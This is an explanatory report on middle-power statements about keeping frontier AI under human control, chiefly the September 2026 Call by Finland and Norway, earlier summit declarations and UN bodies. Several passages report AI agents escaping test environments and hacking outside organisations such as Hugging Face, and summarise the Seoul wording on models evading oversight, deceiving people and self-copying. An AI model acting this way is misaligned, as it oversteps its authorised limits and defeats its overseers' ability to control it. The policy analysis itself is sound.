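# Middle-power statements on keeping AI under human control, and how the great powers respond

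## What is a middle power, and what does a joint statement do?

The September Call is a joint statement by the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission, who declared on 21 September 2026 that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. Finland and Norway launched it at the United Nations in New York, and the President of the Republic of Finland published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The United States and China, whose companies build most of the world's most capable AI models, did not sign it.

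Groups of states have issued statements on keeping AI under human control since 2023. The governments that lead them are mostly middle powers, a category with a long history and no agreed membership. The statements create no duty under international law.

### Frontier models, control and verification

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) treat these models as a subset of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, and note that a general-purpose model can be far from the frontier. Lawmakers who want a workable test tend to use training compute, the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the threshold for a frontier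 model at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, a tenth as many.

Unlike either number, a capability threshold is based on what a model can do. It is a defined level of ability, such as being able to break into a well-defended computer network without human help, at which a duty or a consultation between governments begins. This is closer to what governments worry about but harder to apply, because somebody has to test the model first and the result depends on how thorough the testers are.

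Human control is people's ability to direct, oversee, correct and stop an AI system. Loss of control occurs when a system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two developers published accounts of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. The September signatories cite incidents broadly like these as a reason to act now. An agent that oversteps its instructions but stops when its operators switch it off does not meet the full definition of loss of control.

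Verification means checking whether a claim about an AI model is true, and is easily confused with evaluation, which measures what the model does. Between states, verification is how one party finds out whether another is keeping an agreement. This is difficult for AI because private companies hold so much of the evidence.

### Middle powers and great powers

*The Middle Power Moment* (Patrick, 2026) notes that the idea of a middle power goes back at least to the sixteenth century, when the Italian diplomat Giovanni Botero described a class of states between the great and the small, each strong enough to stand without help from others. Australian and Canadian diplomats revived the label after 1945 because they wanted a role for their countries in the new United Nations. Patrick finds that there is still no agreed definition, set of thresholds or list of middle powers.

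Scholars have defined middle powers by material capability, conduct and identity, and Teo (2023), in *The Study of Middle Powers and Their Behaviour*, notes that these approaches are not mutually exclusive. Each has problems. Material capability includes population, economic output and military strength, but nobody has settled the cut-offs. Patrick treats the category as relative, so in a world that the United States and China dominate, it could include most of the other seventeen countries in the G20, the forum of large economies.

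The test of conduct classifies a state by what it does, in particular whether it builds coalitions and works through multilateral bodies. Higgott (2026), who helped develop this approach with two colleagues, now concedes that middle powers were never as internationalist as the model suggested and that many other states also seek compromise. The model was also developed with the Nordic countries, Australia and Canada in mind, all rich, Western and friendly to American leadership. Higgott thinks today's more typical middle power hedges between Washington and Beijing, issue by issue. *Whose Middle Power Moment?*, from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), also argues that the conventional category fits Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia poorly.

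The remaining option is self-description, and Higgott suggests, perhaps half seriously, that only states that nominate themselves should count as middle powers. But governments claim the title for their own reasons, and IEEE (2026), the Spanish defence ministry's institute for strategic studies, blames this freedom to claim it for a gap between how such states present themselves and how they behave.

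Several important states would reject the label "middle power". Britain and France are former great powers and still hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council, with veto power. India regards itself as a future great power, and Brazil prefers to call itself "major" or "emerging". Higgott finds it "somewhat cavalier" to count France and Germany as middle powers.

Writers on AI avoid most of this argument by using the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies after the United States and China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) groups Europe, Japan and South Korea together because none of them can match either leader across the whole range of AI technology. Schwab and colleagues adapt the term to mean a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making still affects how companies deploy AI. Britain, France and India all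 qualify under this definition, which does not take permanent seats on the Security Council into account. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada do build general-purpose models, but at the end of July 2026 both were estimated to fall below California's compute threshold for frontier developers, though a single large training run could put either company above it.

In this usage, the great powers are the United States and China, the two states that lead in frontier AI. Russia is not included, despite its nuclear arsenal. A middle power is any other state with real economic, technical or diplomatic weight. This narrow usage is helpful because it identifies what these states share, which is that they must live with models that foreign companies build and that they can neither license nor tax. Its drawback is that it groups Britain with Kenya, although the two have very different means. It also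 does not describe every signatory of a "middle-power statement". Iceland, Latvia and Moldova signed the September Call, though they are small states by any material measure, while Britain and France were absent from the first list.

### Treaties, resolutions and declarations

A treaty is an agreement by which states accept duties under international law. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) explains that the parties' intention decides whether a text is a treaty. The usual signs of that intention are signature, ratification, a date of entry into force and registration with the United Nations. Once the treaty is in force, a state must perform it in good faith even where its domestic law conflicts with it. If a state breaches the treaty, a state injured by the breach can claim reparation and, within limits, retaliate.

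The UN's member states adopt General Assembly resolutions through the Assembly's procedure. The Assembly has no formal power to legislate, so its declarations can state a norm without making it law. They carry weight because almost every government in the world took part, including those that would have preferred different wording.

Political declarations such as the September Call follow no standing procedure. Some governments draft a text and others add their names, making a public commitment that creates no legal duty. A well-known example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and human rights in Europe. Its parties specified that it was not eligible for registration with the United Nations as a treaty. *Soft Law* (2009) places such non-binding agreements between mere policy statements and law in the strict sense.

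Signing a treaty is usually a first step, after which a parliament or other national body has to approve it, whereas a political declaration needs nothing further once a leader has signed. Endorsing a declaration means much the same as signing it, and governments often use the word for those who join after the launch. The September Call remained open for endorsement, so any count of its supporters needs a date. The Finnish list showed 20 countries on 21 September, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gave 21 the next day.

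A government or official who welcomes a text approves of the initiative without becoming a party to it, which is weaker than signing. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the September Call on the day of its launch, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). He urged member states to explore the institution it proposes, but he is not among the signatories. In their text, the signatories "welcome" other recent initiatives without naming or joining any.

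### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and colleagues place rules on three sliding scales: obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds those who accept it, and precision is how unambiguously it specifies what they must do. Delegation is how far they have authorized a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes or make further rules. The scales can vary independently. For most purposes, they are more useful than a simple division into binding and non-binding texts, which is too coarse because some treaties require almost nothing and some declarations are very detailed. The table gives Abbott and colleagues' scores for some familiar arrangements, which they simplify to high and low. Its last row applies the same scheme to one clause of the September Call.

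| Text or arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna ozone convention (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Group of Seven | Low | Low | Low |
| September Call, clause on a new institution | Low | Low | Low |

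In this clause, the signatories call for UN member states to "explore creating an international institution". To "call for" something is to recommend it, so the clause sits near the bottom of the scale of obligation, just above texts whose parties expressly deny any intention to be bound. "Explore" would be a weak verb even in a treaty. The founding articles of the International Monetary Fund require members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies, which Abbott and colleagues consider a weak obligation at best. The signatories also addressed the clause to all UN members, most of which had not signed.

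Precision is low because the signatories set no deadline, name no forum, and do not say what would count as having explored the idea. One meeting might be enough, so no government could show that another had failed to comply. The signatories do list what the institution should be able to do, including enabling verification and convening states when models cross capability thresholds, but they do not define those thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out.

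The clause delegates no authority to anyone, even though the institution it proposes would be the kind of third party that the scale's delegation measure covers. A hard version might read: "Each party shall admit the institution's inspectors before any developer on its territory releases a model above 10^26 training operations." That version contains a duty, a numerical threshold and an outside body with a right to enter.

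Abbott and colleagues stress that legal form is separate from content. A declaration can have the same content as a treaty. The September signatories call for "mandatory" pre-deployment testing, which means checking a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before a company releases it. They want this testing to be required, but their statement does not legally oblige any company to do it.

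### The case for texts that do not bind, and against them

The most obvious advantage of a declaration is speed. It needs no ratification, so leaders can respond to events within weeks, while a treaty can take years. A declaration also requires little of the states that sign it. Abbott and colleagues observe that states often choose softer arrangements where they dispute the norms and guard their autonomy closely, as they do on AI safety. A government that does not know what models will be able to do in two years also has good reason not to commit to a numerical rule now, and may prefer to state a principle while it learns more.

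A joint statement can also affect later bargaining. A focal point is a solution that parties settle on because each expects the others to do so, and wording that twenty governments have already accepted can serve as one when negotiators draft a firmer agreement. Patrick gives the example of a coalition led by France and Costa Rica that set out in January 2021 to protect 30 per cent of the Earth's land and sea. Less than two years later, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the target. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was aspirational, but a binding covenant on civil and political rights later spelled out many of its concepts. These cases show that aspirational texts can lead to firmer commitments, but not how often they do, because writers tend to pick the successes. Abbott and colleagues take no position on whether international rules generally become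 more legalized over time, and they cite whaling as an area where the level of legalization has stayed largely constant.

Leaders also sign joint statements to show voters at home that they take a danger seriously. Officials and campaigners can then quote the statement when a ministry is slow to act. But a promise made without any sacrifice is weak evidence of what the government will do, and other states know this.

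The standard objection is that declarations replace action. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, made this objection to the September Call in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He thinks politicians are losing control of the companies that make the technology, not of the technology itself. He argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while those companies carried on, and that the EU and the American government could already hold developers liable under existing European legislation and laws against computer intrusion. In *Hard v. Soft Law*, Shaffer and Pollack warn more generally that binding and non-binding instruments often work against each other. For instance, a government that dislikes a strict rule can promote a mild declaration on the same subject and then cite it as proof that the matter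 is being dealt with.

Spielkamp's argument is strong for the European Union, which has a law on frontier models and can be slow to enforce it, but weaker for most other signatories. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models in any of the jurisdictions they mapped outside the EU, so a declaration could displace only a law that governments there have not yet written.

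## What had states agreed about control of AI before September 2026?

The September Call followed almost three years of summit declarations on AI. Governments adopted one at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, two in Seoul in May 2024, one in Paris in February 2025 and one in New Delhi in February 2026. All five are political declarations, and none gives an outside body any authority. They differ mainly in the dangers they name and the states that signed them. The counts in the table come from official lists and announcements.

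| Text | Host | Who joined | United States | China | Britain | Wording on loss of control or human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Britain | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | "issues of control"; "appropriate human oversight" |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | None |
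| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | "evade human oversight" |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | India | 86 countries and 2 organisations at launch; 89 and 2 by 24 February | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

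### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain convened and chaired the first AI Safety Summit. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the summit aimed to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. On the opening day, 1 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration, which the UK government (2023) announced as a world first. The official text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ends with a list of "countries represented" and has no signature page. New Zealand joined later, bringing the total to 29 countries.

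The governments said frontier models could be dangerous through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it. They thought both problems arose partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do, so their abilities are hard to predict. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it.

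The governments mention human oversight in a different part of the declaration, where they discuss AI in housing, employment, health, justice and other parts of daily life. They list "appropriate human oversight" among about ten subjects that need attention, including fairness, privacy and bias. They had not yet said that, because a very capable model might escape its operators' control, people must keep the ability to direct and stop it.

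The governments' promises were modest. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop domestic policies to address them, accepting that national approaches might differ. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The text also softens commitments with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, including in the most important one, where the governments resolve to identify and understand frontier risks "and as appropriate act".

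A smaller group went further the next day. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders of ten countries and the EU, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, recognised the importance of governments and developers working together on testing models. Although the summit is known for including China, China was not part of this group or its more practical work.

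### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders adopted one text and ministers another, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published both as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration, was adopted by the same eleven parties as the testing statement at Bletchley: the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU. It contains nothing about loss of control or human oversight. The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals" and backed the creation of AI safety institutes. An annex lists ways those institutes might work together, such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring safety incidents and building evaluations.

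The ministers were much more specific, and their text comes closer to describing loss of control than any other summit text before September 2026. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", and they named ways this could happen: getting round safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, and copying or adapting itself without explicit human permission. The distinction between capability and propensity is important because a model may be able to deceive its operators but never do so, and testers need different methods to test for each. The ministers also wanted developers to build in safeguards "such as the capacity for meaningful human oversight".

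The ministers also planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless mitigated, and hoped to have proposals ready before the following summit in France. They acknowledged that they had a role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of dangerous models developed in their own countries. On Abbott and colleagues' scales, this language is more precise than anything in the Bletchley Declaration but no more binding, since its key words are "plan" and "ambition".

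Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the ministerial statement. Brazil, China and Ireland were on the Bletchley list but did not sign, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* reports that Chinese officials, academics and companies did attend in person and that China took part in the ministers' discussion of safety.

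Sixteen developers, including one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, and a firm from the United Arab Emirates, agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more organisations had joined by February 2025. The companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. When announcing the deal, the UK government said that in the extreme case they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, though each company would judge for itself what counted as sufficient. No government made a comparable promise at any of these summits.

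### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 and co-chaired it with India. Its name no longer included "safety", and the organisers had widened the agenda. The Council of the European Union's internal note to member states, *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), described a broader scope than at the two earlier summits and listed five topics: AI for public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance.

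The same note shows unusually clearly how governments negotiate a summit statement. The European Commission obtained authority to negotiate on 2 December 2024. It then showed successive drafts to officials from the EU's member states at meetings on 14, 21 and 31 January, and the officials sent back written comments. The version that came to the Council on 4 February contained changes made in response. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that every member state voted to endorse it two days later, before any leader arrived in Paris.

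Two officials, Singh of India and Verdier of France, had also chaired a working group on AI governance for the summit. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes seven months of meetings among 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. The group's job was to find points of consensus and map the fields in which AI needed governing, from technical standards to safety frameworks.

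The resulting statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with its list of signatories, does not mention loss of control or human oversight. The participants wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", and they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their part in safety cooperation. The only specific risk they committed to keep addressing was AI's effect on information integrity. They did not mention the thresholds for severe risk that the Seoul ministers had hoped to have ready by then. Their priorities were access to AI for poorer countries, avoiding market concentration, good effects on jobs, and sustainability. Practical results included a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network to study AI's effects on work. The French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle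 durable et inclusive* (2025), has a footnote limiting the statement to civilian uses of AI.

Press reports differ on the number of signatories. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* counted 61 countries, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave 64 signatories in all. The Canadian and French government lists are more authoritative, and they are identical, with 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission.

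China signed the declaration and the United States and Britain did not, the reverse of what had happened in Seoul. The United States gave no immediate explanation. According to HCAMag, a British government spokesperson told reporters that the declaration contained little on global governance. Reuters reported that Keir Starmer's spokesperson said Britain would only sign initiatives in its national interest. The British complaint about governance is some evidence that widening the agenda had a drawback, although a government that declines to sign has an incentive to find a respectable objection to the wording.

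### New Delhi in February 2026 and Evian in June

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and this time the United States, China and Britain all endorsed the declaration, as did Russia and Iran. Observers expected the text on Friday, but it appeared late on Saturday, 21 February, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The delay did not alter the substance. A revised draft that EU officials received eleven days earlier, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final text except for small corrections and a blank for the number of countries.

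The published totals differ because governments kept joining after the launch. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations at the launch. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within three days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), which draws on India's Press Information Bureau, gives the resulting total of 91. The list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 entries because it includes Bangladesh but not yet Costa Rica or Guatemala. The two organisations it lists are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

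The text has seven parts, which the Indian hosts called chakras, on subjects such as access to computing resources, skills, science and energy efficiency. In most of them, the participants state a shared aim and then "take note of" or "recognize" a voluntary product of the summit, such as a charter on spreading access to AI or a playbook for training workers. In diplomatic usage, to "take note of" something is to acknowledge that it exists without approving or rejecting it. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a document of a few pages.

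The declaration contains nothing about loss of control or human oversight, and the words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in it. In the part on "Secure and Trusted AI", the participants recognise the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". They also recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of shared technical tools and benchmarks that countries may choose to use.

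The G7 summit at Evian, France, in June 2026 included a meeting on AI. The G7's members are the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. The United States and several middle powers can therefore discuss AI there without China, much as in the leaders' group at Seoul, but most of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration are not members.

### Why the emphasis moved from catastrophe to access

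Governments wrote about AI's risks less directly and with less urgency in New Delhi than they had at Bletchley. At Bletchley they declared that deepening their understanding of the potential risks was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they noted, in a similarly constructed sentence, that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important".

The change had begun by the second summit, in Seoul. President Yoon Suk-yeol of South Korea proposed safety, innovation and inclusiveness as the three values for AI in his opening remarks, according to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024). His science minister afterwards described the same three as the goals of AI governance. Safety had dominated the agenda at Bletchley six months earlier and was now one of three goals, though the Bletchley governments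 had also written about bridging the digital divide and favouring innovation.

The Paris signatories stressed the urgency of narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. India began its declaration with a Sanskrit principle of welfare and happiness for all, and with the belief that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) highlighted that belief when explaining the EU's endorsement. Middle powers also shared a political motive. Fortune reported that many people hoped the New Delhi summit would help such countries shape AI and prevent a few American and Chinese companies from keeping most of its benefits. By contrast, US vice-president JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety.

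Not everybody welcomed the change. Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that discussion of AI's risks was pushed aside in Paris, and that many experts worried about deepening divisions between countries. Fortune described the week in New Delhi as strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments.

The number of participating countries roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, which probably explains part of the shift. A government with no frontier developer and little computing power has a more immediate interest in obtaining AI than in restraining it. But the larger membership cannot be the whole explanation, because Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia had all accepted the Bletchley wording on catastrophic harm.

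No summit after Bletchley produced a text on control that both great powers endorsed. This does not establish that governments must choose between including the great powers and addressing control. In New Delhi, both powers joined and the text left out control, which is consistent with such a trade-off. But both had accepted explicit language on control at Bletchley in 2023, and the United States refused to endorse the Paris text even though the drafters had left control out. There are also few cases to compare, and the American administration changed between Seoul and Paris.

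Finland and Norway, the two states that launched the September Call, had not previously signed, in their own names, any summit declaration that mentioned human oversight or loss of control. Neither was on the Bletchley list or either of the Seoul lists, although Finland is a member of the EU, which took part in all three. Both signed in Paris and New Delhi, but those declarations did not mention either subject.

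### The United Nations track

The summits were by invitation and left out most of the world. Every member state could take part in negotiations at the UN, which ran alongside the summits from 2024. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on safe and trustworthy AI by consensus, and the leaders at Seoul welcomed it. That September, an expert advisory body set up by the secretary-general delivered its final report, with seven recommendations, according to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a "global public good"*.

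A few days after that report, on 22 September 2024, the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology attached to the broader Pact for the Future. In the compact, which is not a treaty, member states committed to promoting "robust human oversight" of AI systems. They also committed to creating two UN bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence on risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments and others would discuss policy. Five months later, the participants in Paris reaffirmed the plan for both bodies but left out the compact's phrase on human oversight.

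The compact left the size, membership and powers of the two bodies for later negotiation. The Assembly settled them in a resolution adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution covers only non-military uses of AI. The panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual summary of the evidence, which is meant to inform policy but not recommend specific policies. Governments scheduled the first Global Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

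Both bodies therefore rank low on the scale of delegation. The panel can report that models have become harder to control, but it cannot demand access to a model, and the Dialogue cannot require a developer to test one. They do have a standing that the summits lack, because each summit host chooses the guests and the theme. That allowed control to disappear from the agenda between Seoul and Paris, whereas the panel reports every year, whoever hosts the summit.

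Sweden and Zambia co-facilitated the UN negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, and Costa Rica and Spain co-facilitated those on the 2025 resolution. The president of the General Assembly appoints facilitators, who are normally countries' ambassadors to the UN, to guide negotiations among all the members. The president usually chooses two, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, so that neither group sees the process as belonging to the other.

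Facilitators first ask delegations what they want, then write a first version, called a zero draft. Delegations propose additions and deletions, in meetings and in writing, and the facilitators issue successive revisions. When the facilitators think a text is close to acceptable, they can put it under a "silence procedure", in which the text goes forward unless a delegation objects by a set deadline. If a delegation objects, they return to negotiating the disputed passage.

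This gives a facilitator considerable influence over the wording, because other states have to argue for removing a phrase they dislike or adding a proposal that was left out. But facilitators cannot simply write what their own governments want, since they need language that no determined member will block. The safest choices are phrases that states have accepted before, or verbs that demand less of them. If one group wants a panel that recommends policies and another wants no panel, both could accept a panel that summarises evidence and recommends nothing.

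Facilitation lets middle powers influence a text that the great powers will also have to accept or openly oppose. It requires diplomatic skill and a reputation for fairness more than wealth or computing power, which is why Zambia and Costa Rica could do it. Those who launched the September Call had more freedom over the wording, since a government that objected could only decline to join.

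## What does the September 2026 Call for Control say, and who signed it?

The September Call followed hacking incidents involving AI agents and public warnings about AI's dangers. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, said their models had also hacked other organisations during testing. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the chance of that above 10 per cent. Days later Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called for AI development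 to slow down. The September signatories refer to the incidents and the warnings in one sentence each and name no company.

### How Stubb and Støre prepared the text

Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he and Finnish President Alexander Stubb were responding to concerns from AI companies' own representatives, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Much of what is known about the next step comes from Wall Street Journal interviews with leaders and their aides, which reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες* retold in Greek. Støre said that Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney replied by message within ten minutes that of course Canada was in.

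At about the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with President Emmanuel Macron of France on Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, French islands off Newfoundland. Macron's government was asking the UN Security Council to take up AI and security. Carney had proposed a global "technological stability" body, so he probably needed little persuading. The ten-minute reply suggests that he agreed to the idea before his officials had studied the wording, unless they had already seen a draft.

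When they launched the text, neither leader named the officials who wrote it. It is not publicly known when work began, how many governments received a draft, or whether any of them changed the wording. It is also unclear whether the drafters consulted the companies or approached the US and Chinese governments beforehand. If the executives' warnings in the text are the ones from September, the drafters settled the final wording in less than two weeks. That would be very fast compared with the 2025 Paris statement, which EU officials alone had discussed for weeks.

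### Three principles

The body of the text is about 240 words long and has a short preamble, some general principles and three numbered demands. The table shows who has to act under each clause and what the signatories did not define.

| Clause | Who must act | Operative words | What the signatories did not define |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Nobody named | "must remain" | What counts as control, and who judges it |
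| International law | Nobody named | "must be developed and used" | Which rules apply |
| Access to AI's benefits | "We", which could mean the signatories or everyone | "must", "without widening the gap" | How to measure the gap, and who pays |
| First demand | Companies | "call for", "develop" | Which companies and models, which evaluators, how much access |
| Second demand | Governments and regional organisations | "call for", "coordinate", "strengthen", "ensure" | Which incidents are serious, and who receives the reports |
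| Third demand | UN member states | "call for", "explore" | Which thresholds, who decides that a model has crossed one, where the institution sits |

The central statement of the September 2026 Call for Control is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". This is firmer than anything in the earlier summit texts, including Bletchley's "appropriate human oversight". The signatories made control a requirement for all AI, although the title mentions only frontier models.

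But the subject of the sentence is AI, which cannot accept a duty, and the signatories do not tell any government, developer or operator to make the sentence true. They also do not define control, so a company might claim to satisfy the principle even if it can switch a model off but cannot predict what it will do, or if its staff only read the logs afterwards.

The next sentence requires that people develop and use AI "in line with international law", without naming a treaty or branch of law. International law mainly binds states, so it usually reaches private developers through their governments. The sentence may therefore matter most for governments' own use of AI, including by their armed forces. Unlike the French version of the Paris statement and the UN resolution on the scientific panel, the September text does not exclude military AI. It mentions no weapons, but DCNews' *22 de state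 susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian retelling of an interview that Stubb and Støre gave to Politico, lists autonomous killer robots, biological weapons and cyberattacks as three major dangers.

On access, the signatories say that oversight must grow "without widening the gap between countries". That is a smaller promise than narrowing the gap, which the Paris signatories had called urgent. It probably responds to fears in countries that import AI that new safety rules could make the best models more expensive or unavailable to them. In the second demand, the signatories add that countries in all regions should have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation, but they pledge no money. Such access could help a Kenyan ministry judge a foreign model, but it would not provide the model or the chips to run it.

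### Three demands

Sources in both initiators' countries, Finland and Norway, call the text an appeal. The launch release from the President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), uses the word *vetoomus*, an appeal or petition. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, by Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026) for the public broadcaster NRK, uses the Norwegian equivalent, *opprop*.

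The signatories welcome recent initiatives without naming them. They may have meant several company initiatives that The Straits Times listed: a draft code of conduct from Microsoft on 14 September, a partnership on independent evaluation between Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture on 18 September, and safety proposals that OpenAI published on the day of the launch. If so, they were praising voluntary work by the industry they wanted to test.

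**Companies.** The first demand is for companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It is addressed to companies and does not ask any parliament to pass a law, though some newspapers made it sound stronger. krone.at's *KI-Regulierung*, for example, told Austrian readers that the signatories had called for binding safety rules. A developer could call its testing mandatory if its own protocol required its staff to test every model. The requirement for independent evaluation is harder to satisfy in-house, since "qualified evaluators" must have "sufficient access to assess risks". The signatories do not say who decides whether an evaluator is qualified or access is sufficient. An evaluator who can only type questions into a finished product will learn much less than one who can examine the model with its safeguards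 removed.

A duty to test before release would not have prevented the cases that prompted the Call, because the agents did their damage while developers were testing them. More testing without better containment could create more opportunities for such damage. "Transparent safety protocols" might cover containment during a test, but the signatories do not mention containment.

**Governments.** The second demand is the easiest for the signatories to carry out themselves. Germany, Singapore and Canada could agree on a common form for reporting serious incidents without anyone else's consent. The strongest verb in the three demands is "ensure", which applies to access to expertise and evaluation. But governments can share only what they know, so a government would first need its developers to report to it, and many of the signatories have no frontier developer. It is also unclear which incidents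 count as serious. If an agent leaves its test environment but affects nothing outside, one government might call that a serious incident and another a minor fault.

**UN member states.** The third demand, to explore an international institution, has the most ambitious subject but the weakest wording. Anews reported that Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Call gives the AI institution a looser role, to "enable verification", which could mean inspecting developers or merely publishing methods for others to use. The Swiss report on cash.ch went further than the text and described a body that sets binding standards and carries out inspections.

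Stubb and Støre deliberately left open whether the institution would belong to the UN. DCNews quotes Stubb as saying that an IAEA-like body within the UN was "our personal preference", but that he did not want people to reject the idea just because it came under the UN. enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek retelling of the same interview, took this as an allusion to President Trump's scepticism about the UN. Støre said he would be glad to see the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 take up the subject, because those forums are more focused than the UN. The signatories of the Call only ask UN members to explore an institution and do not say it must belong to the UN, although Hindustan Times described it as "under the UN framework".

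The institution would also convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", but nothing in the text obliges anyone to stop training or withhold a model. Finding out that a model had crossed a threshold would also require access to developers, most of which are in the United States and China. Many analysts therefore expect a standards body to have little effect without the support of both governments, according to reporter.gr. Altman and Amodei, who both lead major AI developers, called for a global organisation to set AI standards in speeches at the UN two days after the launch.

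### The original signatories

The list that the President of the Republic of Finland published at the launch has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission.

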